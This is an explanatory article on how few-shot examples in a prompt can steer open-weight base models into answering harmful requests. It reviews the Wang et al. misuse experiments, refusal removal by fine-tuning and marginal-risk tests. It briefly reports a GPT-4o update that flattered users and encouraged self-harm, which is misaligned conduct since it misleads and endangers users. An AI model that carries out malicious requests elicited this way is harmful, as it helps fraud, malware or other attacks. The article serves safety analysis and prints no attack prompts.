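# Safeguards for open-weight base models against misuse through in-context learning

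## What a base model is and why its release is disputed

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further. In pretraining, a developer runs an immense body of text through a neural network and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, so that the network gets better at predicting the next word. Large models have billions of weights. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

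Many developers let outsiders use their base models, often by publishing the weights. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, covers 41 selected entries from 17 model families, with a cutoff in late August 2026. Releasing base models is contentious because they have not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and because developers cannot take back published weights.

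### From predicting text to answering questions

A model can be good at predicting text without being good at answering questions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives a harmless example, comparing GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with extra training in following instructions. The prompt was a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. In the published output, GPT-3 continued with more requests of the same kind, asking for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution for a six-year-old. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon and took pictures of what they saw. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 continues the prompt as if it were text on a random web page. A list of similar requests is a plausible continuation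 of such a page.

Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. For InstructGPT, OpenAI paid people to write examples of good answers and to rank several of the model's outputs. It trained GPT-3 on the written answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and then used the second model's scores as a reward in further training of GPT-3. Fine-tuning is a broader term for any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. It includes most of post-training, but also other work, such as a hospital training a finished model on its own radiology images.

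Post-training InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power and data used for pretraining. Even so, raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI suggested that post-training mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. If that is right, a developer who publishes a base model also publishes most of the assistant's abilities, which others could use if they found another way to bring them out. The 2% figure is from 2022, however, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. A current base model therefore probably has a smaller share of the finished assistant's abilities than GPT-3 did.

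Another way to bring the abilities out is in-context learning, a model's capacity to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Suppose a user writes three questions a child might ask, puts a two-sentence answer after each, and adds the question about the Moon landing at the end. The most likely continuation is now a two-sentence answer. With k worked examples, the prompt has the form x₁ y₁ x₂ y₂ … xₖ yₖ x, where each x is a question and each y its answer, and the model's continuation serves as the answer to the last x. This involves no training and leaves the weights unchanged, so a new prompt without the examples gets the old behaviour back.

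### Open weights and open source

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but most are not open source in the sense programmers have long used, which would also require releasing what outsiders need to rebuild the model: the training data, training code and documentation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most developers of leading models withhold these. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops large models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has adopted an intermediate definition for AI that requires weights, architecture, code and "sufficiently detailed data information", but not the complete data. *Reimagining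 Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports that this compromise remains contested.

Whether a developer releases the training data along with the weights hardly matters for misuse, because anyone with the weights can already run and alter the model. It matters more for judging safeguards. If a developer reports that it removed dangerous documents before pretraining, outsiders need to see the data to check this directly.

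### What a developer gives up on release

A developer that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet can monitor how the model is used, change the model, close the accounts of people who misuse it, and withdraw it. The developer loses all of these powers once the weights are public.

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could monitor use and ban accounts because every request passed through its own system. When someone runs downloaded weights on private hardware, the developer does not see the requests and has no account to close.

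Developers also cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model or force updates to them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's 2025 releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledged at launch that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to cause harm, and that OpenAI would be unable to add protections or revoke access. A developer can always publish a corrected version, but it reaches only those who choose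 to install it, and someone who wants the flaw will keep the old copy.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. The decision to release therefore has to allow for methods of misuse that nobody has thought of yet, which are much harder to test for than the model's current behaviour.

Both sides of the dispute over open-weight models accept that release is irreversible. The dispute intensified in July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost and the US government weighed restrictions, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. Dozens of companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in defence of open models. The signatories grant that released weights are beyond the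 developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they argue that defenders need capable models too and that wide access lets more people find and fix weaknesses. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but thinks broad access to dangerous ones is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. The question is pressing because advanced open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

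### Three places for a safeguard

A developer can put a safeguard in the training data, in the weights, or in the software around the model. How much of the safeguard remains after release depends heavily on where the developer put it.

One safeguard is to remove documents on a dangerous subject from the training data before pretraining, so that the model never learns about that subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with text on biological hazards in *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering suits open models because it leaves no suppressed ability for anyone to restore, though someone can still try to teach the model the subject or supply the missing facts in the prompt. However, a developer may not discover that the filter worked badly until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start from scratch.

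Developers can build safeguards into a model's weights by training it to behave differently, for example to refuse harmful requests, or to forget something it has learned. Unlike safeguards that stay on the developer's servers, these have the advantage of being included in the download. But anyone who has the weights can train them further, and Tse and colleagues report that a few steps of fine-tuning will often undo current methods of making models refuse requests or forget dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most make this difficult.

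Companies that host their own models rely heavily on filters, software around the model that reads what users type and what the model produces, and blocks what looks harmful. OpenAI warned businesses adopting its open-weight gpt-oss models that some of them would have to build extra safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. A conscientious business will do that work, but an attacker running the weights can simply leave the filters out, so they do little to prevent deliberate misuse of an open-weight model.

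A base model has, by definition, not been trained to refuse requests, and it is usually published without filter software that users must run. Unless the developer filtered the training data, the model has no deliberate safeguards, and only its clumsiness hinders misuse.

### Clumsiness as protection, and the case for something better

*Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a prevalent assumption that base models are safe from misuse because they follow instructions poorly. The assumption has some basis, since a base model may repeat the question, invent further questions, add unwanted background, or give an answer in an unhelpful form. Newer base models can fail just as badly. On *ContractBench* (2026), a set of 33 tasks that all require a model to operate software tools, ten base models with between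 1.5 and 72 billion parameters all scored 0% because they lacked the format for calling a tool and produced free-form text instead.

But no one designed this clumsiness as a protection, and it varies greatly with the task and the pretraining data. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no examples or special formatting, and had another model judge whether each response tried to answer the question or merely continued the text. The Qwen2.5 base models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, tried to answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often, and Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model. They suspect that Qwen's developers mixed question-and-answer text into the pretraining data. Adding four worked examples to the prompt lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math's average score on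 five mathematics benchmarks from 38.2% to 23.8%. Qwen2.5-7B, which appears in both studies, tried to answer all of the mathematics questions but failed all of the tool tasks. Anyone relying on clumsiness as a safeguard would have to test for it separately in each model and for each kind of request.

Wang and colleagues challenged the assumption and found that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to make base models carry out malicious instructions. The models they tested included Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released the year before. Meta could not have corrected the copies already downloaded.

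They then asked whether base models should stay open in spite of the risk. Their answer was yes, since companies and researchers both depend on them, but with safeguards. They named three requirements that a good safeguard should meet:

- It blocks misuse through examples in the prompt.
- It preserves the quality of the model's output.
- It changes the base model little enough that others can still build specialised models on it.

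The list is a sensible way to judge any safeguard proposed for a base model, but it is harder to satisfy than it looks. A translator who shows a model three pairs of sentences uses the same in-context learning ability as a person who shows it three harmful answers, so a safeguard that made the model worse at learning from examples would fail on quality. A safeguard has to target the dangerous subject without weakening that general ability. Requiring adaptability creates a different problem, because a model that honest developers can easily retrain is also easy for attackers to retrain.

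The three requirements don't include surviving fine-tuning, although Wang and colleagues use malicious fine-tuning as a standard of comparison for their own method. A safeguard could meet all three and still fail after a short round of further training. It would still have some value, because attackers would have to fine-tune the model, which takes some expertise, while misuse through examples takes no training or expertise. But for published weights, tamper resistance should be a fourth requirement.

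Wang and colleagues did not propose a defence that meets their requirements, leaving that to later work. They tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and left open whether their findings extend to newer and larger models.

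## How examples in a prompt make a base model follow instructions

A base model can infer a task that its prompt never states. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) gives a harmless example. The prompt has two finished lines, "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and a third that breaks off after "Marie Curie was". On its own, the third line could continue in many ways, such as "a physicist" or "born in Warsaw". After the two finished lines, GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

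The model is only doing ordinary next-word prediction here. It processes the whole prompt as one text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Both finished lines have a nationality at the point where the third line stops, so nationalities become more likely there and occupations less likely. But the prompt doesn't include Curie's nationality, so the model can only have learned it in pretraining. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge from pretraining. Researchers call a prompt with no examples "zero-shot" and a prompt with a few examples "few-shot".

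### Selecting a task the model already knows

Xie and colleagues explain the effect as Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities in the light of evidence. They start from the fact that documents are coherent over long stretches. A short biography in an encyclopedia tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, for example. A model will predict the next word of such a text better if it can infer what kind of text it is. Xie and colleagues call the hidden property that governs a document its "concept", and write the model's prediction as a weighted average over all concepts:

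p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The left-hand side is the probability of a particular continuation. On the right, p(output | concept, prompt) is the probability of that continuation if the text follows a given concept, and p(concept | prompt) is the probability of that concept given the prompt. The examples affect the prediction through this second factor. As they accumulate, the probability concentrates on the one concept that fits them all, and the other concepts stop influencing the prediction.

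Some invented numbers show how fast this can go. Suppose the model initially gives a probability of 10% to the concept "state each person's nationality" and 90% to everything else, and each example is five times as likely under the nationality concept as under the alternatives. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds by five, so they go from 1:9 to 5:9, then 25:9, then 125:9. The probability of the nationality concept rises from 10% to 36%, then 74%, then 93% after three examples. In the general proof, the weight of each wrong concept relative to the right one shrinks roughly as exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples and r is a negative number that measures how much worse the wrong concept fits an average example. With the invented numbers, r is −ln 5, or about −1.6.

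Few-shot prompts are unusual documents. A real biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each such jump is weak evidence that the text is not about nationalities at all. Xie and colleagues prove that the model still settles on the right concept if each example carries more information about the concept than the jumps take away. Longer examples carry more information, which makes this condition easier to meet.

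Xie and colleagues tested the theory on small models trained on artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Adding examples made no difference when all the training documents came from a single concept, and in-context learning also failed when the prompts followed concepts missing from the training documents. Even where in-context learning worked, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. In some settings the first few examples made the model perform worse, which Xie and colleagues attributed to the distracting structure of the prompt. A similar effect may explain why worked examples lowered Qwen2.5-Math's mathematics scores.

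On this account, the examples select a task the model already knows rather than teach it new facts. Someone who prompts a base model with harmful examples therefore gets what the model learned in pretraining, in a more usable form. This is why filtering the training data could limit this kind of misuse.

It is less certain how well this account applies to large models. Xie and colleagues assumed that a simple statistical process generates documents and that the task in the prompt was among those in the training data. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian treatment to large language models. Other work suggests that models do more than select a task they have already learned. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes a study in which transformers, the type of network behind current language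 models, handled classes of functions they had not met in pretraining. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) separates recognising a familiar task from inferring an unfamiliar rule, and cites evidence for both. In some language tasks, examples with wrong answers still help, which suggests that the model is mainly picking up the format. In function-learning experiments, however, models work out relations they have never seen.

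So the strict claim that examples only select a known task is probably false. But the weaker claim about facts still holds. Even a model that infers an unfamiliar rule from a prompt can only get facts from the prompt, its pretraining data, or what it can deduce from the two.

### Three examples in place of post-training

If a prompt can select a task, it might also be able to select the general task of being a helpful assistant. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They first measured what post-training changes. They had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 questions. At each position in each answer, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens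 that differed most were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". Most of the factual content was in tokens on which the two models agreed.

These percentages overstate how similar the two models are in use. At every step the base model was given the chat model's answer so far, whereas a base model working alone has to start the answer itself. The models also differed most in the first few tokens, which determine whether a model answers, refuses or lists further questions.

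Lin and colleagues then wrote a fixed prompt, URIAL, containing a general description of a good assistant and three worked examples. OpenAI's models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. Mistral-7B, a base model, averaged 4.63 with the prompt, while the developer's own post-trained version averaged 4.44. Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 with the prompt, and its post-trained version 4.67. The smaller Llama-2-7B did slightly worse than its chat version, at 4.33 against 4.47. Lin and colleagues don't recommend the prompt as a general replacement for post-training, and say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need post-training.

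On 200 harmful requests, Llama-2-70B scored 1.50 for safety with a plain prompt and 4.96 with URIAL, close to the 5.00 of its chat version. The URIAL prompt describes a responsible assistant, and one of its examples shows the assistant refusing a request to hurt someone. When the only example left was a question about renewable energy, the safety score was still 4.88. A prompt can therefore make a base model cautious as well as helpful. But the model is cautious only while that prompt is in use, and whoever runs a downloaded model chooses the prompt.

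### How far prompted base models fall short

Lin and colleagues used their own test set, and later results were less favorable. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried the same prompt on MT-Bench. In this established test, a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and a judge scores each answer out of ten. They had access to the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI has never released.

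| Model family | Base model with URIAL: first question | Base model with URIAL: follow-up | Post-trained model: first question | Post-trained model: follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 3.91 | 7.14 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 4.65 | 8.29 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

Llama-2-70B, one of the models on which URIAL had looked good, is an exception. The other base models in the table trail their post-trained versions by a point or more on the first question and by much more on the follow-up. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the follow-up scores were low because all the examples in the prompt were single exchanges. When they extended the examples to two exchanges, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding more single-exchange examples improved first-question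 scores only up to somewhere between 10 and 30 examples.

For large models, the gap between the prompted base model and the official assistant on first questions grew from Llama 2 to Llama 3, which fits the view that post-training now contributes more of a finished assistant's ability. But the harm a prompted base model can do depends on how good its own answers are, not on how much better the assistant's would be, so a wider gap is not evidence that newer base models are safer. Among the smaller models, the prompted score on first questions rose by more than a point from one generation to the next, while the gap hardly changed.

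Zhao and colleagues also found that base models follow instructions better, even without examples, when the software running them uses suitable settings for picking among the likely next tokens. With such settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions, against 7.00 with the full URIAL prompt. Post-trained models were far less sensitive to the settings. Some earlier impressions of how badly base models follow instructions may therefore be partly due to unsuitable settings.

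On the first question in a conversation, fine-tuning a base model on a small set of examples was not clearly better than putting the same examples in the prompt. With Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods did about equally well up to 50 examples. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to catch up. Fine-tuning did much better on follow-up questions. For someone who wants a good answer to a single question, a prompt can therefore replace a small fine-tuning run.

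Two papers from 2026 suggest that a base model can come close to its post-trained version on a narrow task when the prompt lays out the format, but may fail on open-ended questions without examples. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) put 236 expert-written questions on linguistics, logic and literature to 17 models, without worked examples. The two base models, DeepSeek V3 Base and a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, showed almost none of the competence under test, and their post-trained versions did markedly better. Foster and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training adds linguistic competence piece by piece. But without examples in the prompt, the test can't distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that has it and fails to produce an answer. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison, because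 it gave base models and their post-trained versions the same six worked examples before asking them to apply a rule. The base models worked, though "not cleanly". On simple mechanical rules they scored at or below their post-trained versions almost everywhere. The one exception was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, which scored 0.85 on one rule against 0.78 for its post-trained version.

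### The misuse experiments

Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to harmful requests. This kind of misuse involves showing a base model a few harmful questions with their answers, then asking a new one so that the model follows the pattern and answers it too. They tested five base models: Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the Chinese models Baichuan2-7B and InternLM-7B. They collected 240 harmful requests, 30 in each of eight categories that OpenAI's rules prohibited: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, fraud, physical harm, pornography, violations of privacy, and economic harm.

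For comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the same requests to the base models with a plain prompt and with URIAL. They also fine-tuned the chat versions of the five models on a small set of harmful examples, to see what an attacker with some skill and hardware could get. GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on how well it obeyed the malicious user (relevance), how concise it was (clarity), how accurate it was (factuality), how much evidence it gave (depth) and how technical it was (detail). They used the mean of the five ratings as a measure of risk.

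| Base model | Plain prompt | Prompt with harmful examples | Chat version after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.05 | 4.30 | 3.93 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2.83 | 4.15 | 3.75 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.13 | 4.20 | 3.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 2.24 | 3.80 | 3.54 |
| InternLM-7B | 2.59 | 3.99 | 2.96 |

Harmful examples raised every model's average score by more than a point, and every base model then scored higher than the fine-tuned chat model from its own family. Model size made little difference within the Llama 2 series. Llama-2-7B averaged above 3.9 in all eight categories. The examples also worked in Chinese, German and French, though English gave the highest scores. Wang and colleagues concluded from these results that a base model prompted this way is about as risky as a model fine-tuned for malicious purposes.

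### What the average score measures

The conclusion depends on the average, and the average has a serious flaw. The URIAL results for Llama-2-70B make it visible.

| Llama-2-70B | Relevance | Clarity | Factuality | Depth | Detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 3.55 | 4.01 | 3.86 | 2.21 | 2.02 | 3.13 |
| URIAL prompt | 1.22 | 4.99 | 4.99 | 3.77 | 1.49 | 3.29 |
| Harmful examples | 4.22 | 4.97 | 4.85 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 4.20 |
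| Malicious fine-tuning | 3.14 | 4.86 | 4.79 | 3.44 | 2.28 | 3.70 |

With the URIAL prompt, the model scored 1.22 for relevance on a scale that starts at 1, which means it mostly did not comply. One would expect this, since the prompt raised the same model's safety score to 4.96 in Lin and colleagues' tests. Yet its five scores (1.22, 4.99, 4.99, 3.77 and 1.49) average 3.29, higher than the 3.13 for the plain prompt, which got far more compliance. A clear, accurate and well-argued refusal scores nearly full marks for clarity and factuality. The average therefore does not measure harm, because it would rank a prompt that makes the model decline harmful requests as more dangerous than the plain prompt.

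Counting quality only to the extent that the answer complied could repair the measure. One way is to rescale relevance and the mean of the other four aspects to run from 0 to 1, then multiply the two. For Llama-2-70B, this gives 0.04 for URIAL, 0.32 for the plain prompt, 0.38 for malicious fine-tuning and 0.64 for harmful examples. The calculation is rough because it multiplies averages, while a proper version would multiply the scores for each answer. Still, it correctly ranks URIAL lowest and preserves the main finding that harmful examples made the base model's answers more useful to a malicious user.

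The comparison with fine-tuning is less convincing. On all three Llama 2 models, the maliciously fine-tuned chat version scored lower for relevance than the base model with a plain prompt: 3.92 against 3.93 at 7 billion parameters, 3.28 against 3.70 at 13 billion, and 3.14 against 3.55 at 70 billion. Fine-tuning that leaves a model less obedient than an untouched base model is a weak standard. Wang and colleagues showed that examples can beat one fairly unsuccessful attempt at malicious fine-tuning, but their experiment doesn't show whether examples can match a competent one.

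With plain prompts, the Llama 2 base models scored 3.55 to 3.93 for relevance, so they were already engaging with many of the harmful requests without examples. Adding examples raised relevance by 0.5 to 0.7 points, and on Llama-2-70B it raised depth and detail by well over a point each. These models' clumsiness lay more in giving thin responses than in refusing or being unable to respond.

The scores are also uncertain because GPT-4 was the only judge. Wang and colleagues revised the scoring instructions until people approved 87.5% of GPT-4's explanations. But a person can find an explanation reasonable without knowing whether the malware would run or the fraud would succeed, so the factuality scores in particular are weak evidence of whether the harmful answers would have worked. The average counts all eight categories alike, even though their answers differ greatly in how useful they are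 to an attacker. A hateful paragraph does its harm as soon as someone posts it, whereas a technical answer matters only if it is correct and hard to find elsewhere.

More recent work scores harmful answers in other ways. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses a yes-or-no judge, where yes means that the answer provides harmful or actionable help that fulfils the request. Refusals and vague replies count as no, which removes the URIAL problem but no longer distinguishes degrees of harm. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) kept those degrees by having people label both the request and the response on a four-step severity scale. In their records, 61% of responses were less harmful than the request, 36% were equally severe and 3% were worse. They also tried language models as graders and found that these detected harm unevenly between prompts and responses, even after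 calibration on data. This is another reason to be cautious about results that rely on a single automated judge.

Even a perfect score for harmful content would not show whether anyone could do more harm with the model's help than without it, which is what matters most for release decisions. Wang and colleagues did not measure this, nor did they compare the models' answers with what a search engine returns for the same requests. All five base models date from 2023. The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 are far more capable, so their answers to harmful requests could be more useful.

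No one appears to have published a replication on newer base models. The nearest evidence comes from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which tested how often base models complete unsafe prompts. A standard base model produced harmful completions 44% of the time, compared with 11% for one pretrained with safety measures. These results support the view that base models often comply with harmful requests, but they don't measure the effect of adding worked examples.

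A replication on newer base models could come out differently, because they differ from Llama 2 in more than ability. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Refusals were identified by stock phrases such as "I cannot", and some of those by the oldest model, LLaMA 1, were incompetent responses in which it claimed not to understand. Readers pointed out that the two newer models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, may owe their refusals to their pretraining data. Google had filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's data, and Alibaba had mixed instruction data into the pretraining of Qwen2, the successor of the Qwen model in the test. Pythia, an older model with publicly documented training data, refused only 13% of the requests, but it refused all of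 them when the prompt opened with a description of a helpful and polite assistant.

The Bayesian account can explain these refusals. In text about polite assistants, the assistant often declines to do something terrible, so a model trained on enough of this text will sometimes continue that way. But such refusals are a by-product of the data, like the clumsiness, and no developer has trained the model to keep refusing when the prompt makes a different response more likely. Newer base models may therefore refuse direct requests more often than Llama 2 did and also be better at following whatever examples are in the prompt. Only testing the models could show which effect is stronger.

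### Examples and post-trained models

Examples in a prompt can still affect how a post-trained model behaves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that examples of harmful advice led one Gemini model to give misaligned answers to roughly three in ten questions, many of them on unrelated subjects. Several other leading and open-weight models showed no such effect. The Gemini figure may be too low, because people who re-read a sample of the answers found failures that the automated judge had missed.

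The same unevenness appears on harmless tasks. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested 20 instruction-tuned models on very simple instructions, with and without three worked examples. The examples increased the share of acceptable answers for 12 models, mostly by a little. In the Qwen family, the models with 1.5, 3, 32 and 72 billion parameters benefited, and those with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion did not. Neither size nor post-training is enough to predict how a model will respond to examples.

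## How much risk a base model adds to what is already available

A harmful answer from a base model does extra damage only if the person asking could not have got equally good help elsewhere. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to the risk that already exists from other models and tools.

### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security into a test for open models, including image generators. It has six steps:

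1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples and reached opposite conclusions about marginal risk. They found that open image models added a good deal to the risk of fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but someone can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and then pass it to users with no technical skill. Real victims had already come forward, and good defences were hard to find. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws,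 because attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model.

The low marginal-risk rating for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improvements in models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions look less reliable in late 2026, when attackers are running AI agents against hundreds of organisations. A marginal-risk finding should therefore state when it was made, especially if it supports a permanent release.

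Kapoor and colleagues also applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They considered those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. Wang and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation, because it does not assess the existing risk or the existing defences.

The test isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't compare the risk with the benefits of openness and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

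### Applying the test to in-context misuse

The threat is that someone downloads a base model, writes a few harmful examples into the prompt and asks a new question. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open model into four groups: ordinary users who never alter the weights, skilled developers who can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. In-context misuse matters most for ordinary users, since everyone else can change the model itself. But ordinary users have the least hardware. A good home computer can run a model with 7 billion parameters, while the largest open models need far more computing power. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

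Existing risks and defences vary with the harm. Fraudsters have always written their own scam emails, and a spam filter can catch a scam whether a person or a model wrote it. Much of the written information about biological weapons is already public, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information may not be the main obstacle.

What the base model adds then comes down to a comparison. Let u be how useful a tool's help is for a given harmful purpose, and c what that help costs the attacker in money, time and skill, measured on the same scale. An attacker who chooses sensibly takes the tool with the largest u − c. A new base model b therefore helps that attacker only if

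u(b) − c(b) > max [u(t) − c(t)], taken over every tool t that is already available.

The attacker's gain is the left side minus the right. It differs from person to person because c does. Fine-tuning is easy for an engineer and out of reach for most other people. Wang and colleagues' scores are evidence about u(b), and the simplicity of their method is evidence that c(b) is low. Their only evidence about the right side is the comparison with maliciously fine-tuned chat models, which were a weak standard.

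### The argument from removable refusals

For many base models, the best tool already available is the assistant built from the same model, which developers often publish alongside it. This is the basis of the strongest argument against special rules for base models. Anyone who has an assistant's weights can usually remove its refusals cheaply, as two government testing bodies acknowledge: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The assistant has most of the base model's knowledge and is usually better at answering, particularly over several exchanges. If it is available without its refusals, an attacker has little reason to use the base model, so withholding the base model would inconvenience researchers and protect almost nobody.

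Some assistants rarely refuse harmful requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and found that it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with potential for misuse. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also helped with offensive hacking "without pushback" when AISI and CAISI tested it together, according to The Decoder. These results concern post-trained models, not base models, but an assistant that complies with a simple request is easier for an unskilled attacker to misuse than a base model that needs a carefully written prompt.

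The argument holds only as long as refusals are easy to remove. If a developer made an assistant's safeguards withstand determined fine-tuning but also published the unprotected base model, an attacker could train the base model instead. The risk added by releasing a base model would therefore grow as assistants' safeguards improved.

### Three replies

One reply is that removing refusals takes skill that writing a prompt doesn't require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from an open model. The base model could be the easier option for these people, even when a better assistant exists.

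But unskilled users can still get an assistant without safeguards because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, cite analyses that have already found numerous open models fine-tuned to do harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. An unskilled attacker can therefore ask an altered assistant direct questions, which is easier than writing a prompt for a base model.

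A base model still gives casual attackers an earlier and more dependable option than an altered assistant, though probably not a much better one. The base model is available from the day of release, whereas an altered assistant appears only after somebody has made one. Hosting sites can also take down models that someone has altered for harmful purposes, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal from the main sites as a significant barrier for casual users. The sites have no similar reason to remove a developer's own base model.

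Some releases, such as Meta's original LLaMA and the Pythia research models, contain only a base model, with no official assistant. Since people can't use the same developer's assistant instead, the right comparison is with other developers' open models. A new base model adds little risk if several open assistants are already as capable, but it could add a great deal if it is ahead of all of them, particularly for a team that can do its own post-training.

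OpenAI's worst-case testing of gpt-oss is an example of comparing a release with other developers' models, although the gpt-oss models are assistants, not base models. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, whose weights were already public, performed comparably, so on this test the release added little to what was already available.

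The last reply is that small increases in risk accumulate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that successive releases can raise the total risk substantially even when each seems acceptable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer may publish any model that raises risk by less than 5% over what is already available, and that every new release raises it by 3%. Every release passes this test, but after 20 of them the risk is about 81% higher than it was originally (1.03²⁰ ≈ 1.81). The test doesn't measure this cumulative increase because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Comparing every release with the models available on one fixed date would show it.

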